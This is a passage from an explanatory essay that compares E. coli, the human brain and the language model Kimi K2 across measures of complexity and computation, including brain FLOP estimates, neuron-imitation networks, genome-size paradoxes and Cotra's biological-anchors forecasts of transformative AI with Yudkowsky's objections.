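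This isn't a strict limit on what matching a brain would take, because in theory a system can do very long calculations while erasing few bits. But the real requirement is probably well below it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that neurons and synapses use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the minimum energy.

The energy limit also gives a figure for *E. coli*, which has no neurons or synapses to count. A growing cell uses roughly 10<sup>−12</sup> watts, enough to erase about 3×10<sup>8</sup> bits per second. Most of that energy goes into building new cell material, so the figure is only an upper bound on how much the bacterium could compute.

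Carlsmith's last method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain does this no better than a V100, which suggests 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike through a synapse as one step along a network, and estimated 2×10<sup>13</sup> to 6×10<sup>14</sup> steps per second. Leading supercomputers do 500 to 600 FLOP per step, and the same ratio would give the brain 10<sup>16</sup> to 3×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate. The second estimate assumes that evolution balanced calculation and communication as computer designers do, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

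| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Moravec's retina estimate, scaled up | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina, scaled up | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Image recognition, scaled up | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3×10<sup>17</sup> |
| Energy limit | at most about 7×10<sup>21</sup> |
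| Communication | from 10<sup>14</sup> or less to 3×10<sup>17</sup> |
| Neural networks that imitate single neurons, scaled up | about 2×10<sup>21</sup> |

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gives a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. A single AI chip can now exceed 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second. But Carlsmith stresses that a fast enough computer would also need the right software, which may be extremely hard to create.

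### How large a network does it take to imitate one neuron?

The highest estimate in the table comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a simulated pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. The simulation solves thousands of equations for the voltages and currents along the cell's branches. The researchers used a simulation because nobody can yet record all the inputs of a living neuron at once. They sent random spikes to the simulated synapses and recorded the neuron's voltage and spikes every millisecond. The artificial networks were trained to predict this output from the same input.

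A network with seven layers of 128 units each predicted the neuron's spikes and voltage well. When given a random millisecond in which the neuron fired and another in which it did not, the network assigned a higher chance of a spike to the first 99.1 per cent of the time. It also accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, puts the size at 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one cortical neuron.

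The 99.1 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, a network that wrongly predicts a spike in only 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds when the neuron is not firing produces two false spikes for every real one.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on the voltage around them and therefore on whether neighbouring synapses are active. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units did equally well when the simulated neuron lacked these receptors. One artificial unit was enough for a much simpler simulated neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.

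Carlsmith calculates that running the seven-layer network takes about 2×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, or 2×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. That is two million times his central figure. But Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for smaller ones.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found much smaller models. The seven-layer network has no memory, so it needs a long stretch of past input for each prediction. They instead used a single unit with internal memories that fade at different speeds, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. The unit needed only about 20 of these memories.

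| Network imitating the same simulated neuron | Parameters needed for similar accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven-layer network without memory | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive leaky memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs grouped by branch | 8,000 |

At two FLOP per parameter and a thousand steps per second, the smallest version would need about 1.6×10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s, or 1.6×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. That is roughly a thousandth of the earlier total for the same simulated neuron, so the number of parameters depends heavily on the kind of network used to imitate the cell. The smallest version's parameter count also leaves out information that its designers built in about which inputs were neighbours on the dendrites. When they scrambled this information, the network's accuracy fell.

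The size of the network needed also depends on which cell we imitate and what we want to predict. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size imitate human neurons less accurately than rat neurons, probably because human neurons have larger and more complex dendrites. An estimate for the human brain based on a rat neuron could therefore be too low. But in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, a model that adds up its inputs and applies one function to the sum explained over 90 per cent of the variation in a simulated neuron's voltage. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found that one such function is enough for a type of hippocampal cell if the sodium channels in its dendrites are blocked, but that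 the cell needs several if they are working.

Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggests thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks, which would make the brain far more powerful than people had thought. This doesn't follow from the experiment. Carlsmith points out that we might need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues propose a better test, teaching a real neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the higher estimates.

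### What it costs to simulate cells and brains

Copying a brain, and not just matching its abilities, requires choosing a level of detail. Carlsmith reports rough estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for several levels.

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> |
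| Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| States of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The lowest and highest figures differ by 28 orders of magnitude, entirely because of the level of detail chosen. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the right level lay between spikes and chemical concentrations, a range across which the figures still differ by a factor of ten million.

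Detailed simulations remain far smaller than a human brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a model of part of a mouse's visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them modeled in detail and the rest as simple points. A version with only simple points gave consistent results, so the detail may not have mattered much for what the researchers were studying.

The computation required is still a problem in late 2026. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) calls detailed simulation of large circuits "prohibitively expensive" and trains a neural network to replace the equations. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends a similar approach from single neurons to a whole cell type. It also notes that a real neuron responds a little differently each time, while a detailed model always gives the same response,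 so researchers need even more computation to run the many versions of the model that reproduce this variation.

Simulating a bacterium can take much less computation. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium* that took about ten hours to run through one cell division, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes. It mostly tracks the number of molecules of each kind and leaves out their exact positions. Tracking every atom would take vastly more computation, as it would for a brain.

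A lack of data, rather than of computing power, can hold a simulation back. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The main obstacle was a lack of data about how the neurons work.

### Ten bits per second

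We can also measure how much information comes out of a brain in the form of behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put this at only about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist copies about two words of five letters each per second. English has only about one bit of information per letter, because readers can often guess the next letter from the ones before, so the typist's rate is

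2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

Other tasks give similar results. Someone who set a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so the rate was nearly 12 bits per second. The New York Times (2024) reports that Zheng expected champion video gamers to be faster, but their rate was also 10 bits per second because they have fewer keys to choose from than a typist. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's survey are 30 to 50 bits per second, for recognising objects.

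The senses take in information much faster than behaviour expresses it. Each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. That is about 100 million times the rate of behaviour, and Zheng and Meister think no one has explained the difference. Even one neuron in the cortex can send about 10 bits per second, the same as the rate of behaviour for a whole person.

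Critics mainly object to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but noted that the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. Zheng and Meister deliberately ignore variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key, but small muscle adjustments matter when someone walks over rough ground. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all existing estimates come from people acting through an ordinary body and a fixed set of controls, so they may not apply to other ways of getting information out of a brain.

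The estimate would strengthen Grandpierre's argument that people take in too little information to fill their brains. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 2.5×10<sup>10</sup> bits, or about 3 gigabytes, in 80 years, while the synapses may hold 60 terabytes or more.

Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious sensory input makes up the difference. They discuss kittens that grew up seeing only vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Describing the change in what the kittens saw takes only about two bits, since the stripes covered 40 degrees of possible angles instead of 180. This is a good argument about such simple statistics, but people also learn thousands of faces, places and movements without trying to memorise them, and those must take many more bits.

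A system can do a lot of computation to produce a small output. A chess player may think for ten minutes about a move that takes five bits to write down. Kimi K2 uses about 6×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to produce one token, or two FLOP for each active parameter. A token of English carries about four bits, at four letters per token and one bit per letter. To match the typist's 10 bits per second, K2 would have to write 2.5 tokens per second, which takes about 1.6×10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. If a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it uses about 6,000 times as much computation for the same output. But the brain is also seeing, keeping its balance and learning as it types, while K2 is only producing text. K2 can also write many times faster than 2.5 tokens per second on suitable chips, without any change to its parameters.

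## How the order of the three systems changes with the measure

Biologists tried to rank living things by complexity long before anyone compared living things with language models. They could not find a scale that worked, even though they were only comparing organisms with each other.

### Genomes, genes and kinds of cell

A species' C-value is the amount of DNA in one set of its chromosomes. It hardly varies among members of a species, and biologists expected it to be larger in more complex organisms. Palazzo and Gregory (2014), in *The Case for Junk DNA*, list many cases where it isn't. The human genome is eight times the size of a pufferfish's but a fortieth the size of a lungfish's. The onion genome has about 16 billion base pairs, five times as many as the human genome. According to *Chromatin diminution as a tool to study some biological problems*, some amoebae have 200 times as much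 DNA in the nucleus as humans do, though these figures are less reliable because some amoeba species carry many copies of each chromosome. C. A. Thomas named the mismatch the C-value paradox in 1971, according to *Selfish genetic elements*.

The main reason is that much of the DNA does nothing for the organism. At least half of the human genome is transposable elements, sequences that can copy themselves to new places, and most of these copies no longer work. Extra DNA does so little harm that natural selection cannot remove it from small populations. Palazzo and Gregory find signs of function in only about 9 per cent of the human genome. In their "onion test", they challenge anyone who thinks nearly all of it is useful to explain why an onion needs five times as much DNA as a person.

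Counting genes leaves out the useless DNA, but the results are no closer to what people expected. Humans have about 20,000 genes and the worm *C. elegans* has 19,700, according to *The Primary Role of Noncoding RNA in the Pathogenesis of Cancer*. *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* gives estimates of 46,000 to 55,000 for rice.

Ranking organisms by their number of cell types comes closer to most people's intuitions. *Protein Family Expansions and Biological Complexity* gives about 170 types for vertebrates, five or fewer for fungi, and 30 or fewer for both roundworms and vascular plants, such as oaks. But the count depends on how finely biologists divide cells into types. *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity* gives humans more than 100 types, while a newer survey cited in *Why isn't each cell its own cell type?* found over 400 in 24 tissues by measuring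 which genes were active. In the data behind *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, an organism with ten times as many cells has only about 30 per cent more types, so small organisms have more types for their size than large ones.

All these counts put a person above *E. coli*, but by very different margins. The human genome is about 670 times as long as the bacterium's, or about 60 times if only the 9 per cent with signs of function is counted. A person has less than five times as many genes as *E. coli*, which has about 4,300. A person also has between 50 and several hundred times as many kinds of cell, since bacteria like *E. coli* have at most two.

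### Why no single scale has won

In *Complexity Measures*, Shalizi doubts that humans are clearly more complex than whales, termites or even termite mounds. Counting kinds of cell doesn't separate us from whales, because all mammals have roughly the same kinds. Whales have far more cells, but the number of cells measures body size, as Claussen (2007) points out in *Offdiagonal complexity*. To measure a termite mound, someone has to decide whether the colony that built it counts as part of the mound.

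Simple counts also fail for more general reasons. Standish (2008), in *Concept and Definition of Complexity*, notes that counting parts makes a pile of sand enormously complex, while counting kinds of part makes a shopping list as complex as a Shakespeare play, because both use the same 26 letters. Counting kinds of part is also unreliable for Kimi K2, because the result depends on how the kinds are defined. All its parameters do the same kind of multiplication, so it might have only a handful of kinds, but someone who treats every expert as a separate kind would count about 23,000. Standish concludes that two observers can agree on a system's complexity only if they agree on how to divide it up.

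*Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) describes another difficulty. Identical systems that do not interact should arguably be no more complex together than one of them alone, but systems that interact strongly may become more complex as their number grows. Two unconnected copies of Kimi K2 have twice as many parameters as one copy but almost the same description length. The book concludes that a single measure of complexity for everything is no longer a valid scientific goal.

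Some measures of complexity may reflect one underlying quantity. Standish reports that the biologists John Bonner and Daniel McShea found that measures such as body size and number of cell types tend to rise together. Standish thinks using such measures works best within a single line of descent. Even among related animals, though, measures can disagree. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* reports that complexity at one level, such as genes or tissues, often predicts complexity at other levels poorly. A bacterium and a language model share no line of descent, so there is even less reason to expect measures of their complexity to agree.

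Banerji (2009), in *Existence of biological uncertainty principle*, goes further and offers a proof that no complete and objective measure of biological complexity can exist. The proof represents each property of an organism as a "thread", along with the observer and the observer's instruments. It isn't very convincing, because Banerji assumes that what the observer contributes changes with time and context, which is already close to the conclusion that descriptions of life depend on the observer.

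Some researchers combine several measures into one number. Bailly and Longo (2008), in *Biological Organization and Negative Entropy*, propose

K = αK<sub>c</sub> + βK<sub>m</sub> + γK<sub>f</sub>

where K<sub>c</sub> reflects the variety of cell lineages, K<sub>m</sub> the organism's shapes and K<sub>f</sub> its functions, such as its metabolism and nerve connections. The weights α, β and γ add up to one. A lone bacterium scores close to zero. But Bailly and Longo let the weights change as an organism develops or a species evolves, and nothing in the formula fixes their values. Two people with different weights could therefore rank the same two animals differently.

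*From Molecules to Life* (Böttcher, 2017) gives each system two values and keeps them separate, one for the structure of its molecules and one for the information in its sequences. A protein made of one repeated amino acid can match a working enzyme on the first value but scores zero on the second.

### The three systems side by side

The table below applies the measures from the earlier sections to the three reference systems. It gives a number where one exists and a rank where there is only an argument. "Undefined" means the measure has no clear meaning or no usable value for that system.

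| Measure | *E. coli* | Adult human brain | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the specification (bits) | 9.2×10<sup>6</sup> | 6×10<sup>9</sup> for one copy of the genome | about 8×10<sup>7</sup> for the code; 5×10<sup>14</sup> with the training text |
| Length of a description of the finished system (bits) | 5×10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup>, by molecules | 5×10<sup>14</sup> to 5×10<sup>15</sup>, by synapse strengths | 4×10<sup>12</sup> to 1.7×10<sup>13</sup>, by parameters |
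| Effective complexity and sophistication | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Logical depth | roughly equal to the brain | roughly equal to *E. coli* | undefined |
| Epiplexity (bits) | undefined | undefined | up to about 7×10<sup>11</sup> |
| Functional information (bits) | at most 1.1×10<sup>6</sup>, for growing in a laboratory | undefined | undefined |
| Statistical complexity (bits) | undefined | undefined | at most 2.2×10<sup>6</sup> |
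| Neural complexity | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Perturbational complexity index | undefined | above 0.31 when conscious | undefined |
| Integrated information, Φ | perhaps 2nd | 1st | perhaps 3rd |
| Dynamic depth | level 3 | above level 3 | level 1 |
| Adjustable connections | undefined | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Operations per second | at most 3×10<sup>8</sup> bits erased | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP | 6×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per token; speed depends on the chips |
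| Output (bits per second) | 3rd | about 10 | 1st |

Only six of the fourteen rows have an entry for all three systems. Most of the gaps are in rows for measures that try to separate structure from randomness, which is what many people mean by complexity. Ladyman and Wiesner explain that theorists devised effective complexity, statistical complexity and logical depth as thought experiments, not as practical tools.

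### Where the reversals come from

At eight bits per parameter, Kimi K2's weights take up about 900,000 times as many bits as the *E. coli* genome. If we describe the bacterium's molecules instead, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 180 using Morowitz's count from 1955. Böttcher's method assigns about 129 bits to the structure of each amino acid in a protein. For a cell with three million proteins of 300 amino acids each, that gives about 10<sup>11</sup> bits, and a factor of about 70. The highest estimates based on heat measurements, at 10<sup>13</sup> bits, put the bacterium slightly ahead. Storing the weights at lower precision also reduces the model's figure. NVIDIA's *kimi-k2-thinking* (2025) describes a later version with the same trillion parameters but 4-bit weights, which take half the space.

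This reversal comes from using a different grain for each system, molecules for the bacterium and parameters for the model. If we also describe the model's computer atom by atom, the model outranks the bacterium by more than ever. One gram of silicon has about 2×10<sup>22</sup> atoms, while a bacterium without its water has 3×10<sup>10</sup>. The running model would also outrank a person, because at this grain we are mostly measuring weight, and a server with enough memory for Kimi K2 weighs many times more than a brain.

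The ranking by length of specification depends on what each specification includes. Kimi K2's training code is perhaps eight times as long as the *E. coli* genome but only a small fraction as long as the human genome. Adding the training text makes the model's specification almost 80,000 times as long as the human genome. Adding the person's own input, about 10<sup>16</sup> bits from about thirty years of signals in the optic nerves, would make the person's specification about 20 times as long as the model's.

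The brain's lead over Kimi K2 in the second row also depends on measuring how much a system can store rather than how much it has taken in. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person's genes and a lifetime of learning together supply less than 5 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of what the synapses could hold. Kimi K2 may have absorbed up to 90 gigabytes from its training text, which would put it ahead of the person. This ranking depends on Zheng and Meister's disputed figure for how fast people learn.

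Integrated information (Φ) may reverse the order of the bacterium and the model for a different reason, since it depends on feedback and not on the amount of information stored. A cell's genes are linked by many feedback loops, while the computer that runs Kimi K2 would probably divide into many small parts. The bacterium could therefore have the higher Φ, but this is the least certain ranking in the table. Nobody has calculated Φ for a bacterium, and if its feedback loops are only loosely connected, a single cut could separate them with little loss, so the cell as a whole would have a low Φ.

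Output rate puts the model above the person, though it measures something other than complexity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that researchers dispute the figure of 10 bits per second for human output, and reports about 39 for speech in 17 languages. At four bits per token, Kimi K2 matches the speech rate at about ten tokens per second. A swimming bacterium mostly chooses, about once a second, between carrying on and tumbling to face a new random direction, so it probably comes last.

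On a slow enough computer, however, the same model would have a lower output rate than the person. Output rate is also a poor measure of what happens inside a system. Zheng and Meister calculated an output rate of 0.62 bits per second from recordings of a tethered fly steering in response to a rotating scene, but a single neuron in a fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about that kind of scene.

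### Ranking only where the measures agree

We can avoid choosing a favourite measure by ranking two systems only when all the measures agree. Let M be the set of admissible measures, meaning those that we accept as relevant to the comparison. System A outranks system B if

m(A) ≥ m(B) for every m in M, and m(A) > m(B) for at least one m in M

The intersection ordering keeps only the rankings that all the measures have in common. If two measures rank a pair of systems in opposite orders, the pair is unranked, which doesn't mean the two are equally complex. Adding one measure that reverses a ranking removes that ranking, however many other measures give the original order.

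The intersection ordering also avoids the need to choose weights in Bailly and Longo's formula, because it keeps exactly those rankings that hold for all nonnegative weights. If A scores at least as high as B on every measure, A's total is at least as high whatever those weights are. If B scores higher on even one measure, giving that measure enough weight puts B ahead overall.

The ranking needs a rule for undefined values. If one undefined value were enough to block a ranking, none of our three pairs could be ranked. We could instead compare each pair using only the measures that have values for both systems, but different pairs might then use different measures. System A could outrank B on one measure, B outrank C on another, and C outrank A on a third, making the ranking circular. It is safer to use the same measures for all the pairs.

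**The brain and *E. coli*.** The brain ranks higher in all six complete rows. Logical depth could change this ranking, because nobody can show which of the two is deeper. Any measure that divides by size could also change it. The *E. coli* genome holds over nine million bits in a cell that weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so the bacterium has far more bits of genome per gram than a brain weighing well over a kilogram. The brain outranks the bacterium only if M excludes measures of density and the two are treated as equal in depth.

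The brain and Kimi K2 are unranked if M includes output rate. They may also be unranked if M includes operations per second, since a large enough set of chips can run the model at a higher rate than many estimates for the brain. If M contains only storage capacity, number of adjustable connections, Φ and dynamic depth, the brain outranks the model. That set is reasonable for comparing structure rather than speed, but it leaves out the measures on which the model does best.

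Kimi K2 is ahead of *E. coli* on specification length, operations per second and output, while the bacterium is ahead on dynamic depth and perhaps on Φ. Even without Φ, neither is ahead on every measure. Anyone who calls one more complex than the other therefore has to give a reason for leaving out the measures that favour the other, including self-maintenance in the bacterium's case.

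## Forecasts that estimate AI's computing needs from the brain

Some forecasters choose a single measure, computation, and use it to predict when AI will match people. The argument has four steps:

1. A human brain performs about X operations per second.
2. AI needs about the same number to match it.
3. The computing power that AI developers can afford is now C operations per second, and it grows by a factor of g every year.
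4. AI will therefore match people in about log(X/C) / log(g) years.

If X were a thousand times C and computing power doubled every year, for example, the wait would be ten years.

Carlsmith's estimates show how uncertain X is, but most of the dispute is about step 2. That step assumes that ability depends mainly on the number of operations, and that engineers will use them about as efficiently as evolution did.

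### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec made this argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He scaled up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would reach that speed and AI would match people. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says supercomputers reached it in 2008, though Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed it in 2002. On either date, supercomputers were fast enough by the time Moravec predicted, but AI did not match people then.

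In 2001 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2×10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. The fastest graphics card for home computers that year cost about $1,600 and did roughly 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second, about a twentieth of his figure for the brain. Kurzweil used the size of the genome in a separate argument about how hard it would be to work out the brain's design.

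Kurzweil also expected computing power to keep growing smoothly for decades after AI matched people. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that this growth comes from research done by people, so there would be no reason to expect the old rate to continue once AI could do the research faster.

Both forecasts compared the brain with a computer running a finished AI. They left out training, which takes far more computation than running the AI. *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens or hundreds of years. By 2022 a Japanese supercomputer could do 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a hundred times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, but it had not produced human-level AI.

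### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to correct this mistake by estimating the cost of training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology that serve as starting points for the estimate.

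Three of them, the neural-network anchors, share the same calculation:

1. **Speed.** Cotra starts from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten, because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. The model therefore needs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.
2. **Size.** Existing networks do roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. From this ratio, Cotra gets about 3×10<sup>14</sup> parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain and about 300 times as many as Kimi K2 has.
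3. **Number of examples.** Larger networks need more training examples. In Cotra's formula the number grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.
4. **Length of each example.** Some tasks give feedback within a second, while others take years to show whether a decision was right. Cotra calls this length the effective horizon.

Multiplying these together gives

training FLOP = F × H × K P<sup>α</sup>

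where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K and α (about 0.8) come from experiments with existing networks.

The horizon is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses essay writing to illustrate the problem. If a model has to write a whole essay before finding out whether it is good, each example is long and takes a lot of computation, but a model that can learn to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by repeating that short task. Nobody knew which description would fit scientific research or running a company, so Cotra used three ranges of horizon, centred on about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Making the horizon a thousand times longer multiplies the computation for each example by a thousand, which explains most of the difference between the three results.

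The lifetime anchor instead counts the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by a thousand, partly because networks need much more experience than children do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes, for instance, to read GPT-3's training text.

That gives 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which Cotra thought was probably too low. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and $1 million to train. If a few thousand times as much were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already. Cotra therefore lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, which raised the median to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Training Kimi K2 has since taken 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,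 more than the 10<sup>24</sup> of a childhood, without producing a transformative model, so Cotra was right not to use the childhood figure unadjusted.

The genome anchor assumes a model that matches the brain's computing speed but has only 7.5×10<sup>8</sup> parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched among short genomes that grow into large brains, and engineers might do the same. The anchor therefore combines the size of a specification, the genome, with the speed of the finished system, the brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, because each parameter would have to be used in millions of times more computation than in existing networks.

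Cotra also tested the genome anchor on mice, whose genome is about the same size as the human genome. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power could have been trained to learn new video games quickly for only about $2 million in 2020. Nobody had managed it. The C-value paradox is another reason to doubt that genome size is a useful guide.

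Finally, the evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons:

10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

Cotra treats the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm. This has some justification, because nematodes are so numerous that their nervous systems together do about as much computation as all human brains.

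Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked the total by a different method, converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or body. Their upper limits were 6×10<sup>40</sup> and 2×10<sup>40</sup>, slightly below Cotra's central estimate. But rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, and Ahuja and Schmidt made little progress in estimating how much computation that would take.

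| Anchor | What it counts | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | training a brain-sized network on examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | training a network with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3×10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
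| Neural network, medium horizon | training a brain-sized network on examples lasting hours or days | 3×10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | training a brain-sized network on examples lasting months or years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

Cotra left the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

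The six anchors are based on different ideas of which biological quantity matters. All except the evolution anchor use the same central estimate of the brain's speed, yet the results of those five differ by ten orders of magnitude. Even a perfect measurement of the brain's FLOP/s would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

### Turning orders of magnitude into years

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the medium-horizon network would have cost about $3×10<sup>17</sup>, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to make it affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it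 reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output.

With these assumptions, the chance of transformative AI was about 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra rounded 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The trends combine into the growth of effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, then

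years per order of magnitude = 1 / log<sub>10</sub> g

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) puts the yearly growth factor at 3.6 in the forecasts and 10.7 in more recent data. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at the first rate and 0.97 years at the second.

| Anchor | Years after the lifetime anchor, at 3.6-fold growth | Years after the lifetime anchor, at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
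| Short horizon | 5 | 3 |
| Genome | 10 | 5 |
| Medium horizon | 12 | 6 |
| Long horizon | 18 | 10 |
| Evolution | 23 | 13 |

The highest anchor is ten trillion (10^13) times the lowest, but growth at the faster rate would cover that difference in 13 years. At that rate, Ahuja and Schmidt's lower limit for evolution, a fifth of Cotra's figure, would bring the date forward by about eight months.

These conversions assume constant growth, but Cotra expected growth to slow. Her assumptions for the years just after 2025 imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate 13 orders of magnitude would take 33 years. Later, spending would reach its ceiling and chips would stop getting cheaper, so the highest anchors might never become affordable.

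### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that replacing Moravec's biological quantity with a better one cannot fix the method. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters have a graph only for the first of these, and compares them to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

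Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will match people as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that we take comparisons of computation seriously only because we know less about how each uses it.

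Yudkowsky also thinks that biological estimates are usually too high, for several reasons. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain can do only about 100 sequential steps in the time it takes to recognise something. A chip can do billions in a row. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps have to wait for earlier results. The brain also uses far more energy than physics requires, so its methods of thinking are unlikely to be close to perfect.

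Knowledge also accumulates, so the most efficient known way to build AI should need less computation over time. Yudkowsky recalls an estimate from about 2006 that evolution had used roughly 10<sup>43</sup> operations to produce the human brain. He rejected it as a forecast of the computation AI would need, because rerunning evolution is what someone would do if they had no idea how to design a mind.

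Cotra's model allows for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky argues that researchers will find different methods instead of steadily making the current one more efficient. If algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, as the model assumes, he says the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. He finds this implausible for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go.

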